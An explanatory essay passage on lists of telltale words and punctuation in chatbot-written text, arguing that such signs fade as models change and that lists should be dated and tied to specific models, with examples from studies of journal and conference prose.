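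### What a list of signs needs

A published list of signs should carry a date and name the models it describes. "Delve" became notorious in early 2024, and by the middle of 2025 the newest ChatGPT model used it less than people did. The em dash became notorious in 2025, and by September 2026 it had almost vanished from Claude's default prose. Both signs stayed useful for a little over a year after they became notorious. But negative parallelism also became notorious in 2025, and Zamaraeva and colleagues found more of it in GPT-6 than in GPT-5.6.

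The date of the text matters as well. "Delve" still suggests a chatbot in a 2024 paper, because the models authors used then often produced it. In a text from late 2026, the word is weak evidence unless the author used an old model. Many lists mix signs from different years without dating them, so a reader may use a 2023 sign to accuse someone of using a 2026 model.

Chatbots are also a poor source for such lists. Thelwall and Kousha asked ChatGPT and Gemini which words give away AI writing, and combined their suggestions with words from older studies to make the list of 80. The chatbots suggested "moreover", "furthermore", "thus" and "importantly", but all four became rarer in journal articles between 2021 and 2025. Graphite did find that Gemini 3.1 Pro overuses "furthermore" in web articles. Scientists already used such words freely, so a model that uses them often may not stand out in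 a journal.

Companies that help people disguise AI text treat the signs as temporary. Writehuman, for example, updates its software every month to keep up with the latest ones. Its founder, Ivan Jackson, told the Wall Street Journal that current signs include "rather than" and "essential for". Graphite also found "rather than" among the corrective phrases in GPT-6 Astra, so it may be the next to disappear if OpenAI's developers pay attention to complaints about it.

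Signs that few people notice probably last longer, because nobody has a reason to avoid them. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) covers 14,262 papers from 44 years of the leading conference on how people use computers. The words best known as signs of chatbot text surged around 2024 and then faded. The papers' words had been getting longer and their prose harder to read since before ChatGPT was released, and chatbots seem to have accelerated the change. Kosch and colleagues warn that a list of words checked against one year's texts has a "short shelf life".

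Geng and Trotta recommend measuring the influence of chatbots with common words such as "significant", "is" and "are", which authors don't think to change. This works for a million abstracts, where a small shift in how often a common word appears is easy to measure, but not for a single abstract, because almost every abstract contains "is" or "are", whoever wrote it.
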